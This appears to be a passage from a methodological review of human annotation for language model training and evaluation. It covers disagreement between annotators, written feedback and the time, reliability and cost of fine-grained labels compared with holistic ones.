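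A cheaper clue is whether a label is unusual for the person who gave it. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which concerns arguments with unstated premises, treats these unusual labels as the most likely to reflect inconsistency. A translator who marks awkward style on every page probably has a strict standard. One who marks it once in a thousand sentences may have clicked the wrong button or found a really awkward sentence.

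### When disagreement is worth keeping

*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement" because two different labels can both be valid. This is often true of preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators favored different answers in 24% of pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, not counting cases in which people had only slight preferences or saw a tie.

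The researchers then read samples of these pairs and assigned likely causes, often more than one:

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In one case, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt. Annotators who preferred different answers may have disagreed about what the user wanted. Training on the majority vote would teach the model one interpretation, but not that it could have asked the user what they meant.

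Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from mistakes. That is plausible, but their method can't establish it. They inferred the causes from the answers without asking the annotators, and a difference in length doesn't prove that anyone chose by length. They also had no repeated judgments to show which choices were stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, so some apparent differences in taste are probably choices that would change on another day.

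When an answer contains an error, a split vote may mean that one annotator missed it, or that both saw it and disagreed about how much it mattered. Developers should correct the label in the first case but may want to keep both votes in the second. Showing both annotators the error and asking them to choose again would help distinguish the two cases.

Keeping the votes is useful only if the training method can represent them. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favored one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on agreed ones, even when trained on every annotator's vote. They therefore trained models that predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. These models distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better, with an AUROC 0.16 higher (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation).

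## Agreement and effort in written feedback

Annotators who explain a choice in their own words can show whether they noticed an error and how much it mattered to them, which a bare preference can't. But researchers have no direct way to count agreement on prose. Suppose three people comment on the Moon answer:

- "It was Apollo 11, not 12."
- "The second sentence is wrong."
- "Good on the date, but Collins is irrelevant."

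Suppose two annotators write comments that share no words but probably describe the same fault, and a third doesn't mention it. The third may have missed the error or thought it too small to mention. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), for example, made it optional to mention minor issues that didn't affect the annotator's conclusion. Possible comments also don't form a fixed list, so there is no obvious unit to count and no way to calculate how much agreement chance would produce. Annotators in that study were first given fixed templates, which would have made their comments easier to compare, but they found the templates inflexible and burdensome.

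Researchers therefore use substitutes for agreement. They sort comments into categories, ask other people whether they accept a comment, check whether the comment predicts its author's choice, or test whether following it improves the output.

### Sorting comments into categories

*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) came closest to measuring overlap between comments. Its starting data had comments of 2 to 10 sentences from up to three people on each of about 80,000 AI answers. A language model broke every comment into short principles with a verdict, such as "clarity: yes". A second model compared the principles' meanings, so that "accuracy" could match "correctness". Only about 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles (8%) remained after filtering, mainly because each one had to resemble a principle from every other annotator of the same answer.

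If a point's matches with two other annotators were independent, the 8% rate for matching both would imply a 29% chance of matching each one (√0.083), and less if some points are easier to match than others. Most points therefore had no counterpart even between two people. Annotators may have chosen to mention different things without disagreeing, and Wang and colleagues deliberately made the filter strict. They describe it as comparing principles but not verdicts, so praise for clarity could match a complaint about it.

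Coding the comments also adds noise. Three volunteers checked whether 126 of the principles and verdicts the model had extracted fitted the original comments, and their Fleiss's kappa was 0.447. The majority agreed with the model in 88.9% of cases, so the kappa may be low partly because "yes" was such a common answer.

Agreement is higher with broad categories, but some of it is due to chance. In *Digital Socrates* (2023), at least two annotators chose the same category of flaw in 91.9% of cases. If three people each picked two of eight categories at random, at least two would share a category 89% of the time. Annotators who both choose "incorrect information" may also be objecting to different errors, such as a wrong mission and a wrong date.

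Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, measured how agreement changes with finer coding. Chatbot users often give feedback without being asked, for instance by writing "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" Two of the researchers coded the user messages in about 54 conversations:

| Categories | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- |
| Feedback or none | 0.70 |
| Positive, negative or none | 0.74 |
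| Positive, four kinds of negative, or none | 0.60 |

The four negative kinds were rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for clarification.

Adding a third category can raise kappa if coders rarely confuse it with the others. Suppose two coders each mark 80% of messages as containing feedback and agree on 90% of messages. Kappa is then 0.69. If they split the feedback into negative (65% of all messages) and positive (15%) without confusing the two, they still agree on 90% of messages, but the agreement expected by chance falls and kappa rises to 0.81.

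The drop to 0.60 therefore understates how much agreement fell. If the shares were the same and there were four equally common kinds of complaint, raw agreement would have fallen from about 87% to 67%. Automatic coding did even worse, with GPT-4o-mini giving the right fine label to only 49% of messages when it had to label whole conversations.

These kappas measure how well two readers agreed on what a user meant, not whether two users would have given the same feedback on the same answer.

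### Reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers after scoring both on HelpSteer2's five attributes. Annotators could mark one answer as slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but they couldn't choose a tie. They then wrote a reason, with little guidance on its form. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) used the same scale for 40,476 pairs but limited the reason to one or two sentences and required it to start with the verdict.

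In HelpSteer2-Preference, weighted kappa for the raw preferences was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 when the researchers filtered out disagreements, much as they had for the attribute scores, and to 0.878 when they also excluded pairs with an average preference near zero. Filtering also inflates the 0.890 reported for HelpSteer3-Preference. All these figures measure agreement only on preferences, so two annotators who chose the same answer for different reasons, such as accuracy and layout, count as agreeing completely.

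When annotators are forced to pick the better of two answers, their written reasons can show that they had little or no preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 7.6% of the reasons didn't state which answer was better, including some in which the annotator wrote that the two were equal. Wang and colleagues left these reasons out of the released set to keep the format uniform.

Both teams counted reasons containing words associated with each HelpSteer attribute, and the earlier team also had a language model classify them:

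| Attribute mentioned | HelpSteer2-Preference, words (2024 count) | HelpSteer2-Preference, language model | HelpSteer2-Preference, words (2025 count) | HelpSteer3-Preference, words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% | 16.5% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% | 49.4% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% | 49.5% |
| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% | 9.2% |
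| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% | 31.2% |

About half the reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference mention correctness and about half mention coherence, but these percentages are a poor guide to how much each quality influenced the annotators. The first and third columns cover the same dataset with the same word lists, yet their coherence figures differ by a factor of 19, so the researchers must have counted differently. The lists are also crude because they count both "list" and "relevant" toward coherence, so an annotator who merely notes that the user asked for a list appears to care about coherence.

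The limit of one or two sentences cut the average reason from 483 characters to 215. The average number of attributes mentioned fell proportionally less, from 2.4 to 1.6 by the 2025 count. Short reasons therefore lose less content than their length suggests, although the annotators and prompts also differed.

### Asking someone else to accept a comment

In the study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators approved most of each other's explanations, and checking an explanation was much quicker than writing one. Each annotator spent about 26 hours labeling 500 pairs of statements and explaining the labels, or roughly three minutes per pair. Judging all 1,933 explanations took about 15 hours, or 28 seconds each, though the judges already knew the pairs.

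Colleagues sometimes accept a mistaken explanation, as with the one about newspaper inserts, and their approval says nothing about what a comment leaves out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to write as many criticisms of a summary as they could. Some summaries contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw, and the people who had written those summaries then checked the criticisms. Half the critics could see eight suggestions from a model:

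| | No suggestions | With suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticisms the summary's writer accepted | 73% | 71% |
| Deliberate flaws the critics found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Without suggestions, critics wrote mostly valid criticisms but missed nearly three-quarters of the deliberate flaws. They had been told to read only as much of the source as they needed, which may explain some of the misses. Suggestions helped them find more flaws, while the time they took and the share of criticisms that the writers accepted changed little.

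Another way to measure acceptance is to count how often people edit a draft. In *CriticEval* (2024), annotators revised 25% of GPT-4's comments on single answers, 35% of its comparisons and 48% of its corrected answers. An unedited draft is weaker evidence of approval, because inattentive annotators also leave drafts unchanged.

The code reviews in the study by McAleese and colleagues took far longer, at about 50 minutes each, yet human critiques in the dataset averaged only 126 tokens, or somewhat under 100 words. The contractors must have spent most of the time understanding and testing the code. When contractors started from an AI-written draft, other contractors preferred the result to an unassisted critique in 60.4% of comparisons. The assisted critiques were more thorough but contained more trivial complaints and imaginary bugs.

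Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. They agreed more on whether a critique mentioned a particular known bug than on whether it was thorough or contained trivial complaints. They also rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, so self-ratings are weaker evidence of a critique's quality.

A reviewer who has already read a comment doesn't judge independently either. McAleese and colleagues showed reviewers an AI critic's criticisms of answers that one contractor had rated flawless. In 24% of cases, the reviewers said the criticism revealed a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without criticisms, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers the first had rated flawless. Much of the difference probably comes from real errors, since the critic had picked out suspicious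 answers, but some reviewers may just have found the criticism persuasive.

### Predicting the choice from the reason

If a reason reflects why an annotator chose an answer, a reader should be able to work out the choice from it. Testing this on the HelpSteer data would be circular, because 92% of the reasons in HelpSteer2-Preference state the choice and the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines require annotators to state it. In a fair test, researchers would remove the stated choice and ask someone to guess it from the rest of the reason. Correct guesses would still show only that the reason is consistent with the choice, because an annotator who chose carelessly can still write a reason that supports the choice.

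Wang and colleagues tested whether the reasons help a model learn preferences. Their model, which wrote a full reason before its verdict, picked the better answer with 88.1% accuracy on RewardBench, while the same kind of model trained only to name the better answer reached 90.0%. The reasons seem to have lowered accuracy most on mathematics and code (84.9% against 90.9%), while on difficult chat questions they helped slightly (82.2% against 80.0%).

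Written feedback can still be useful for training. In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the principles that annotators had in common, and these models outperformed models trained on preferences when both used matched data. Extracting the shared principles may have removed much of the noise that a model picks up when it imitates whole paragraphs.

### Revising the output

A comment ought to be useful if someone can follow it and produce a better answer. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave comments from three annotators to a separate group of people, who edited the answers. In early rounds, many editors ignored the comments and changed what they disliked, so whether an answer got better or worse could have depended on the editor rather than the comments. The researchers also excluded answers that most annotators had called perfect or not helpful at all,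 so the test can't assess comments on those.

Comparing a revision with one made without the comment shows whether the comment helped. Saunders and colleagues did this with a model revising its own summaries, and the revisions made with criticism were better only when they selected the best of several criticisms.

The judge matters as well. Liu and colleagues took chatbot answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model write new ones, either with or without using the complaint. A reward model then compared the answers, sometimes with the complaint in view:

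| Comparison | First answer wins, judge sees complaint | First answer wins, judge doesn't see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New answer using the complaint against the original | 89% | 61% |
| New answer without the complaint against the original | 81% | 86% |
| New answer using the complaint against new answer without it | 48% | 19% |

A complaint often adds something the user didn't ask for at first, so an answer that follows it can be rated worse when the reward model is given only the first request. Even when the reward model was also given the complaint, using the complaint gave no advantage over having the stronger model start again. People might judge the answers differently.

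### Careful judgment or rationalization

Annotators who have to give a reason might check an answer more carefully, or they might choose on impulse and invent a reason afterwards. Chew and colleagues argue that explanations written during labeling, like those Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, capture the annotator's reasoning at the time. This is more plausible for such explanations than for ones written weeks later, but people can rationalize a choice within seconds.

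In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and had to justify half of their choices. For four of each person's justifications, the page showed the answer they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and their reasons were of normal length and took the usual time to write. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

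So a fluent reason for a choice is weak evidence that the annotator made that choice. But the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were careless. Participants could no longer see the two answers side by side, and some reasons still matched the answer they had originally chosen. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, and 40% showed some awareness of it.

People explaining a choice may also leave out what influenced them. Wu describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They favored the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators cite stylistic qualities such as friendliness in only 5.9% of their reasons. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their guidance kept annotators focused on substance, but annotators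 may equally have learned which reasons to give.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often construct a preference while answering the question. When they do, writing a reason before choosing might change the preference itself, for better or worse. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning annotators to explain before choosing, after choosing or not at all, using pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The HelpSteer preference datasets can't provide that comparison because every annotator had to give a reason, and Wu's study can't because it asked for reasons only after the choice. None of these studies measures, under controlled conditions, how much writing a reason improves the choice, if at all.

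## Time, money and reliability per hour

Developers have limited budgets, so when annotators spend time marking spans or writing reasons, less time is left for labeling other outputs or getting a second opinion on the same one. A finer label has to be good enough to justify the extra time. Some studies find that finer labels take almost no extra time, and others find that they take twice as long or more.

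### Reading time and marking time

A simple model explains most of this variation. Let r be the time an annotator needs to read the material and reach an overall judgment, m the number of marks, and t the time each mark takes. A holistic label takes r, and a finer label takes

r + m × t

Ten marks at 7 seconds each add 70 seconds to a task. That is 17% more time if reading takes seven minutes, but it more than doubles the total if reading takes one minute.

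Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, measured both parts. Two of the researchers and two paid students decided whether movie reviews were positive or negative overall. On some reviews they also put the phrases that supported their decision in bold. The published rates give these times for a review of average length:

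| Annotator | Time to classify | Marks per review | Extra time per mark | Time with marks ÷ time without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First student | 62 s | 5 | 7 s | 1.6 |
| Second student | 28 s | 10 | 9 s | 4.5 |
| First researcher | 37 s | 7 | 5 s | 1.9 |
| Second researcher | 104 s | 14 | 11 s | 2.4 |

The second student took an ordinary amount of time per mark, but looks like an exception because they classified reviews of roughly 700 words in 28 seconds. This is skimming, so the marks made up most of their work.

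Zaidan and colleagues argue that marking evidence takes fairly little extra time because annotators have to find the evidence before they can classify a review. The students' times support this. When they already knew the classification and only had to mark the evidence, they took about as long as when they had to classify the review and mark the evidence. The comparison is rough because each task used a different set of 50 reviews.

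Marking something the annotator has already noticed is much quicker than making a new judgment. Krishna and colleagues' annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause because they had to check every clause against a long story, including clauses they might otherwise have passed over. In Bologna and colleagues' study, physicians rated each of six sentences on three qualities, making 18 ratings instead of three, and their time nearly doubled even though the answers were short.

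| Study | Faster task | Time | Slower task | Time | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Compare four answers in pairs | About 6 min | Mark and correct one answer | About 6 min | 1.0 |
| Minni and colleagues | Compare two captions | 9.5 s | Rate one caption | 10.2 s | 1.1 |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Choose between two answers | 419 s | Choose, mark spans and tick reasons | 455 s | 1.1 |
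| Zouhar and colleagues | ESA with AI suggestions | 52 s | ESA | 58 s | 1.1 |
| Kocmi and colleagues | ESA | 34 s | MQM | 49 s | 1.4 |
| *Contrastive ESA* | ESA, three translations at once | 53.7 s | ESA, one translation at a time | 77.8 s | 1.4 |
| Krishna and colleagues | Score a whole summary | 12 min (planned) | Judge every clause | 15–21 min (estimate) | 1.3–1.8 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Rate a whole answer | 239 s | Rate six sentences | 460 s | 1.9 |
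| Yang and colleagues | Compare two outputs | 115 s | Score one output with a rubric | 284 s | 2.5 |
| Zaidan and colleagues | Classify a review | 28–104 s | Classify it and mark the evidence | 70–248 s | 1.6–4.5 |

The ratios can't be ranked, because the tasks differ in more than their level of detail. The two tasks in the first row, for example, took equally long only because the holistic one involved more reading. Annotators may also be fast because they take shortcuts. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' comparisons may have just favored the longer output.

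The figures for Krishna and colleagues are rough. Their instructions suggested that annotators scoring whole PubMed summaries spend 15 minutes reading the article, 5 minutes on each of three summaries and 5 minutes adjusting the scores, or about 12 minutes per summary. A PubMed summary has roughly 22 clauses. Judging them at 41 seconds each would take 15 minutes, or 21 minutes if the first five took 116 seconds each, as they did on the stories.

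Zouhar and colleagues tested what predicts annotation time in translation. Under MQM, time correlated at 0.30 with translation length but at only 0.06 with the number of errors marked. Under ESA, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.04. Annotators also spent less time per segment in longer documents, probably because they already knew the context. These results fit the model, but the correlations are weak, so most of the variation in time came from other factors.

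Annotators in the study by Kocmi and colleagues also got faster with practice, by 0.20 seconds with each segment under MQM and 0.17 seconds under ESA. At that rate, after 100 segments they would spend 20 seconds less per segment under MQM and 17 seconds less under ESA, which is a large share of the median times. A short trial can therefore make either method look slower than it would be in a long project.

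### Thirty-six seconds for ten spans

CH-Wang and colleagues make the strongest claim that detailed labels take little extra time. Their annotators took 455 seconds to mark up two answers, give reasons and choose the better one, compared with 419 seconds for the choice alone. The researchers attribute the small gap to the difficulty of the choice, which already required careful reading of a hard question and two long answers. This fits the time model, under which reading should take up most of the time here.

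But 36 seconds seems too short for the marking. Annotators marked an average of 5.2 spans per answer, or about 10.4 per pair, so they would have had 3.5 seconds per span to drag the cursor across a passage averaging 80 words, look through a list of about 20 reasons, tick nearly four of them and save the result. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators needed 5 to 11 seconds just to put a phrase in bold. At that speed, 10.4 marks would add 50 to 110 seconds per pair, or 12% to 26%. If ticking the reasons brought each mark to 20 seconds, the increase would be 50%.

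CH-Wang and colleagues cite the movie-review study as earlier evidence that giving reasons adds little burden, but that study found that most annotators took roughly twice as long.

The source of the 419 seconds is also unclear. CH-Wang and colleagues don't describe a separate round in which annotators only chose between the same answers. The only comparisons they describe without highlighting are the 263 they used to evaluate their finished models, which involved other questions and answers. If the two times come from different people or different material, the gap between them doesn't measure how much time highlighting adds. The researchers also excluded times unusually far from the median. This removes breaks, but it can also remove pairs on which someone highlighted unusually many spans, which would make the detailed task look faster than it was. Randomly assigning pairs to one task or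 the other would give a better estimate.

### What the spans were worth in training

Even a 50% increase in time could be a bargain if the labels were much better for training. CH-Wang and colleagues had the model that wrote the answers, Llama 3.1 8B, revise each one in steps, fixing one disliked span at a time. Each step produced a training pair, with the earlier version as the loser and the revised version as the winner. They then trained the same model on different sets of pairs, and four people compared the results:

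| Training data | Number of pairs | Elo rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first revision | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final revision | 277 | 1612 |
| Each step of the revision, random sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each step of the revision, all pairs | 1,303 | 1634 |

The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins. The last model is rated 169 points above the one trained on choices, so people would prefer the last model's answer about 73% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 51% to 81%, so the advantage is probably real but could be tiny.

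Annotators agreed moderately on the choices (kappa 0.47) and hardly at all on exact spans, but a weak passage that only one annotator marked still gave the model something to fix.

The result doesn't show how much the annotators' extra time contributed to the gain, though, because CH-Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on revisions made without human marks. Llama might have improved its answers somewhat if they had asked it to find weak passages itself. They mention this as something to try.

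### Ten pairs from one reading

An annotator's choice between two answers gives one training pair. When the annotator also marks spans, the same session gives an average of 10.4 pairs, one from the choice and one from each disliked span. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their method is more than nine times faster per pair, though they caution against simply counting pairs.

The caution is justified, because ten pairs from one session aren't independent judgments when they all depend on one person's reading of one question. If the annotator misunderstood the question, several of the marks will probably be wrong in the same way. Neighboring pairs also share most of their text, since the winner of one step is the loser of the next. The annotator marked passages as bad and a model decided how to improve them, but no annotator checked that the revisions were improvements.

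If ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two pairs from a session, n pairs are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 10.4 pairs and a correlation of 0.1, that is 5.4 pairs. With a correlation of 0.3 it is 2.7, and with 0.5 it is 1.8.

Training on all 1,303 pairs instead of a sample of 277 raised the Elo rating by only 14 points, which was not statistically significant, so the extra pairs seem to have added little. CH-Wang and colleagues infer that marking even one span per answer might work well, but the sampled pairs came from revisions based on all the spans. The model trained only on first revisions is a closer test of marking one span per answer. Its rating was lower, at 1525, but the data are too noisy to show that it was really worse.

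They also ask whether annotators needed to see two answers. Based on the time model, showing only one would save the most time because it would remove much of the reading. Dropping the liked spans, which the revisions didn't try to fix, would remove only a tenth of the marks.

### When a finer label pays for itself

If two kinds of label measure the same thing, a developer can compare them by asking how many quick labels it takes to match one slow label. Averaging k independent holistic scores divides the variance of their errors by k. If σ_H is the spread between annotators for holistic scores and σ_F is the spread for fine-grained ones, the average of k holistic scores is as precise as one fine-grained score when

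σ_H² / k = σ_F², so k = (σ_H / σ_F)²

A finer label is worth its time if it takes less than k times as long. Krishna and colleagues found average spreads of 14.0 points for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause verdicts, which gives (14.0 / 7.8)² ≈ 3.2. The break-even point varies a lot between their datasets:

| Summaries | Spread, whole-summary scores | Spread, clause verdicts | Break-even point |
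| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuALITY | 18.5 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| PubMed | 11.8 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| PubMed, with copying blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 | 1.6 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 | 3.2 |

On PubMed, clause verdicts probably took 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as whole-summary scores. At that ratio, they gave more reliability per hour on the ordinary summaries, but either method could be better on the summaries written with copying blocked. On the stories, whole-summary scoring would have to be more than seven times faster than clause verdicts to give more reliability per hour.

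This calculation depends on three assumptions. First, annotators' errors must be independent, or extra holistic scores will help less than the formula implies.

Second, neither kind of label can have a bias that all its annotators share, because the spread between annotators doesn't reveal it. Suppose that whole-summary scores are typically off by 5 points in a way all annotators share, and that clause verdicts are off by 10 because they count trivial and serious errors equally. The total squared error of one clause-based score is then 7.8² + 10² = 161. Holistic scores match it when

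14.0² / k + 5² = 161

which gives k = 1.4 instead of 3.2. These biases are invented, but moderate ones are enough to reverse the decision.

Third, the two scales must be comparable. If clause verdicts preserve only 80% of the real differences between summaries, the break-even point is multiplied by 0.8² and falls from 3.2 to 2.1.

The purpose of the labels matters too. The formula applies to a developer who wants an accurate score for each summary. A developer who only wants a system's average score can spend the saved time on new summaries instead of second opinions, and summaries differ from one another whichever label annotators use. In the SQuALITY scores, one model's summaries seem to differ in real quality by a standard deviation of about 12 points, after removing the noise from annotators. The break-even point for the average is then

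(12² + 18.5²) / (12² + 6.8²) ≈ 2.6

compared with 7.4 for single summaries. If two systems summarize the same stories, some of the variation between stories cancels out, and the right figure lies somewhere between the two.

By the same arithmetic, the results of *Contrastive ESA*, taken at face value, mean that showing three translations together made an hour of annotation twice as informative: (20.0 / 17.0)² × (77.8 / 53.7) ≈ 2.0. Adjusting for the smaller differences between systems reduces this factor to about 1.4, with all of the gain coming from speed.

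### Spans suggested by an AI system

Annotators could save time by correcting a machine's error marks instead of finding every error themselves. Zouhar and colleagues tried this with ESA on English–German translations. GEMBA, a GPT-4-based system, marked likely errors, and professional translators removed, changed or added marks before setting the overall score themselves. The researchers chose a system that marks too much rather than too little, because deleting a false mark is faster than searching for a missed error.

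They report that the time per error span fell from 71 to 31 seconds. The time per segment fell much less, from 58 to 52 seconds. The large saving per span comes mostly from having more spans to divide the time by: annotators using plain ESA marked 0.45 errors per segment, while the assisted ones ended up with 1.63, of which the AI system had supplied most. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 spans gives 129 seconds, not 71, so the researchers must have calculated the figure for plain ESA in some other way.)

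If annotators still read everything, the time model predicts a saving of about 10% per segment. Riley and colleagues found something similar with MQM, where revising automatic marks took 12% less time than starting from nothing in Chinese–English, but only 2% less in English–German. The suggestions may be very useful to a developer who needs many marked spans, but they won't save much for one who pays by the segment.

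Another risk is automation bias, in which people accept whatever the machine suggests. Zouhar and colleagues found no sign that annotators grew lazier during the task, since they made about as many edits at the end as at the start. When the system had marked exactly one error in a segment, annotators deleted it 28% of the time. They also caught 71% of the planted nonsense words, none of which the system had marked.

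The check is weaker evidence about errors that GEMBA misses. When GEMBA marked nothing, annotators added nothing in 88% of cases. Zouhar and colleagues take this as evidence that GEMBA finds nearly all errors, but annotators may also look less carefully when nothing is marked.

About 24% of the segments had no suggested errors. The researchers could save up to 24% of the budget by giving these segments full marks automatically, or by leaving out sentences that most systems had translated without a suggested error. Only one pair of systems would change order in the ranking. This would save more than the suggestions themselves did. It is reasonable for ranking systems, but a poor choice for a developer looking for rare errors.

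With suggestions, the correlation between two annotators' overall scores rose from 0.38 to 0.53. By the standard formula for averaging scores, one assisted annotation would be as reliable as 1.9 plain ones. Assisted annotations were also a little faster, so an hour of them would match about 2.1 hours of plain annotation. But these estimates assume that the annotators share no bias. Both saw the same suggestions, so they would agree more even if the suggestions were wrong.

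Zouhar and colleagues also found that 2,000 assisted annotations gave as stable a ranking as 2,500 plain ones. Stability has the same weakness as agreement, since GEMBA's marks, without human annotators, gave more stable rankings than either group's scores. GEMBA and the assisted annotators also both ranked a GPT-4 translation system first, and GPT-4 had made the suggestions. The researchers acknowledge this bias toward systems built on the same model and recommend using a different model for the suggestions. The assisted scores have some outside support, because they matched the 2023 WMT annotators' MQM scores for single segments better than plain ESA scores did.

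### Image ratings on a fixed budget

An early test of fine-grained labels for image models found that the labels could make a reward model worse. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) used about 5,000 AI-generated images, each rated by nine people for how well it satisfied them. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the objects in the prompt, and combined them into a score.

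With the same number of images, the simple model predicted people's ratings of new images better. Its advantage was even larger on a fixed budget, because Collins and colleagues assumed that each attribute would cost as much to label as the overall rating.

This is weak evidence against fine-grained human labels, because AI models supplied the attribute labels. Those labels may have been inaccurate, or the attributes may have been the wrong ones. People who compared images selected by the two kinds of reward model preferred the simple model's choice 25.6% of the time and the other model's 24.9% of the time, and were unsure in the remaining cases.

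A second experiment helps explain this result. Collins and colleagues defined a good image by a fixed rule based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling or chaotic. A reward model trained on those three attributes did better than one trained only on the final verdict. Adding other attributes helped little, and a model trained only on those other attributes did much worse. So extra labels are worth buying when they cover the attributes people care about, but developers often don't know in advance which ones those are.

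Assuming that every label takes equally long also overstated the time needed for fine-grained labels. People took 52.7 seconds to say which of two images was better overall, and 56.1 seconds to judge which was better on distortion. The other seven image qualities took 13 to 24 seconds each, probably because people had already looked at the images, as the time model would predict. All eight together took 186 seconds, which is 3.5 times as long as the overall judgment instead of eight times. Shorter labeling times wouldn't have put the attributes ahead in the first experiment, though, because they did worse even with the same number of images.

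### Expert pay and setup

Reliability per hour and reliability per dollar can be very different when annotators' pay varies. Krishna and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $20 an hour, and Bologna and colleagues paid physicians $25. Yang and colleagues valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of lawyers recruited through a data company at $125, although many of the lawyers worked for free. A median rubric score costs $79 at the higher rate and $10 at the lower, and a median comparison costs $32 at the higher rate and $4 at the lower.

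The study's lawyers spent 242 hours in total, worth an estimated $48,500. The two hourly rates imply that the large-firm lawyers contributed only about 21 of those hours but accounted for 43% of the value. Someone planning a similar study could save more money by choosing which lawyers to hire than by choosing between rubrics and comparisons.

Cheaper annotators don't always save money. On Krishna and colleagues' screening task, Mechanical Turk workers judged 62% of clauses correctly and experienced freelancers judged 90% correctly. If the workers' errors were independent, a majority vote would need about 27 of them to reach 90%. To save money, each worker would have to cost less than a twenty-seventh as much per clause as a freelancer. If the workers shared some mistakes, the vote would need more of them, and each would have to cost even less.

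Finer labels usually need more preparation as well. Before the main study, CH-Wang and colleagues had three annotators mark and comment on 100 answers, and then sorted the comments into a list of reasons. Bologna and colleagues wrote two detailed codebooks and ran two pilot studies to select physicians. Krishna and colleagues paid even the freelancers who failed their screening test. If setup costs S, a project collects n labels, and each label takes T hours at an hourly wage w, the cost per label is

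S / n + w × T

If writing and testing a list of error types costs $4,000 in expert time, it adds $20 to each label in a study of 200 outputs and 4 cents in a training set of 100,000. The $20 is far more than most annotators earn for the labeling.

Many tasks need their own rubric. Legal experts wrote the rubrics that Yang and colleagues used, and other experts reviewed them, but the $48,500 doesn't include that work. A developer can spread the cost by reusing each rubric on the outputs of many models, especially if an AI system does the scoring, but that system has to apply the rubric as experts would. When GPT-5.4 scored the legal outputs with the same rubrics, its ranking of the three quality levels correlated at only 0.20 on average with the lawyers' ranking. For comparisons, the correlation was 0.38. These figures are noisy because each task has only three levels to rank, but they give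 little reason to expect that automatic scoring will recover the cost of an expensive rubric.
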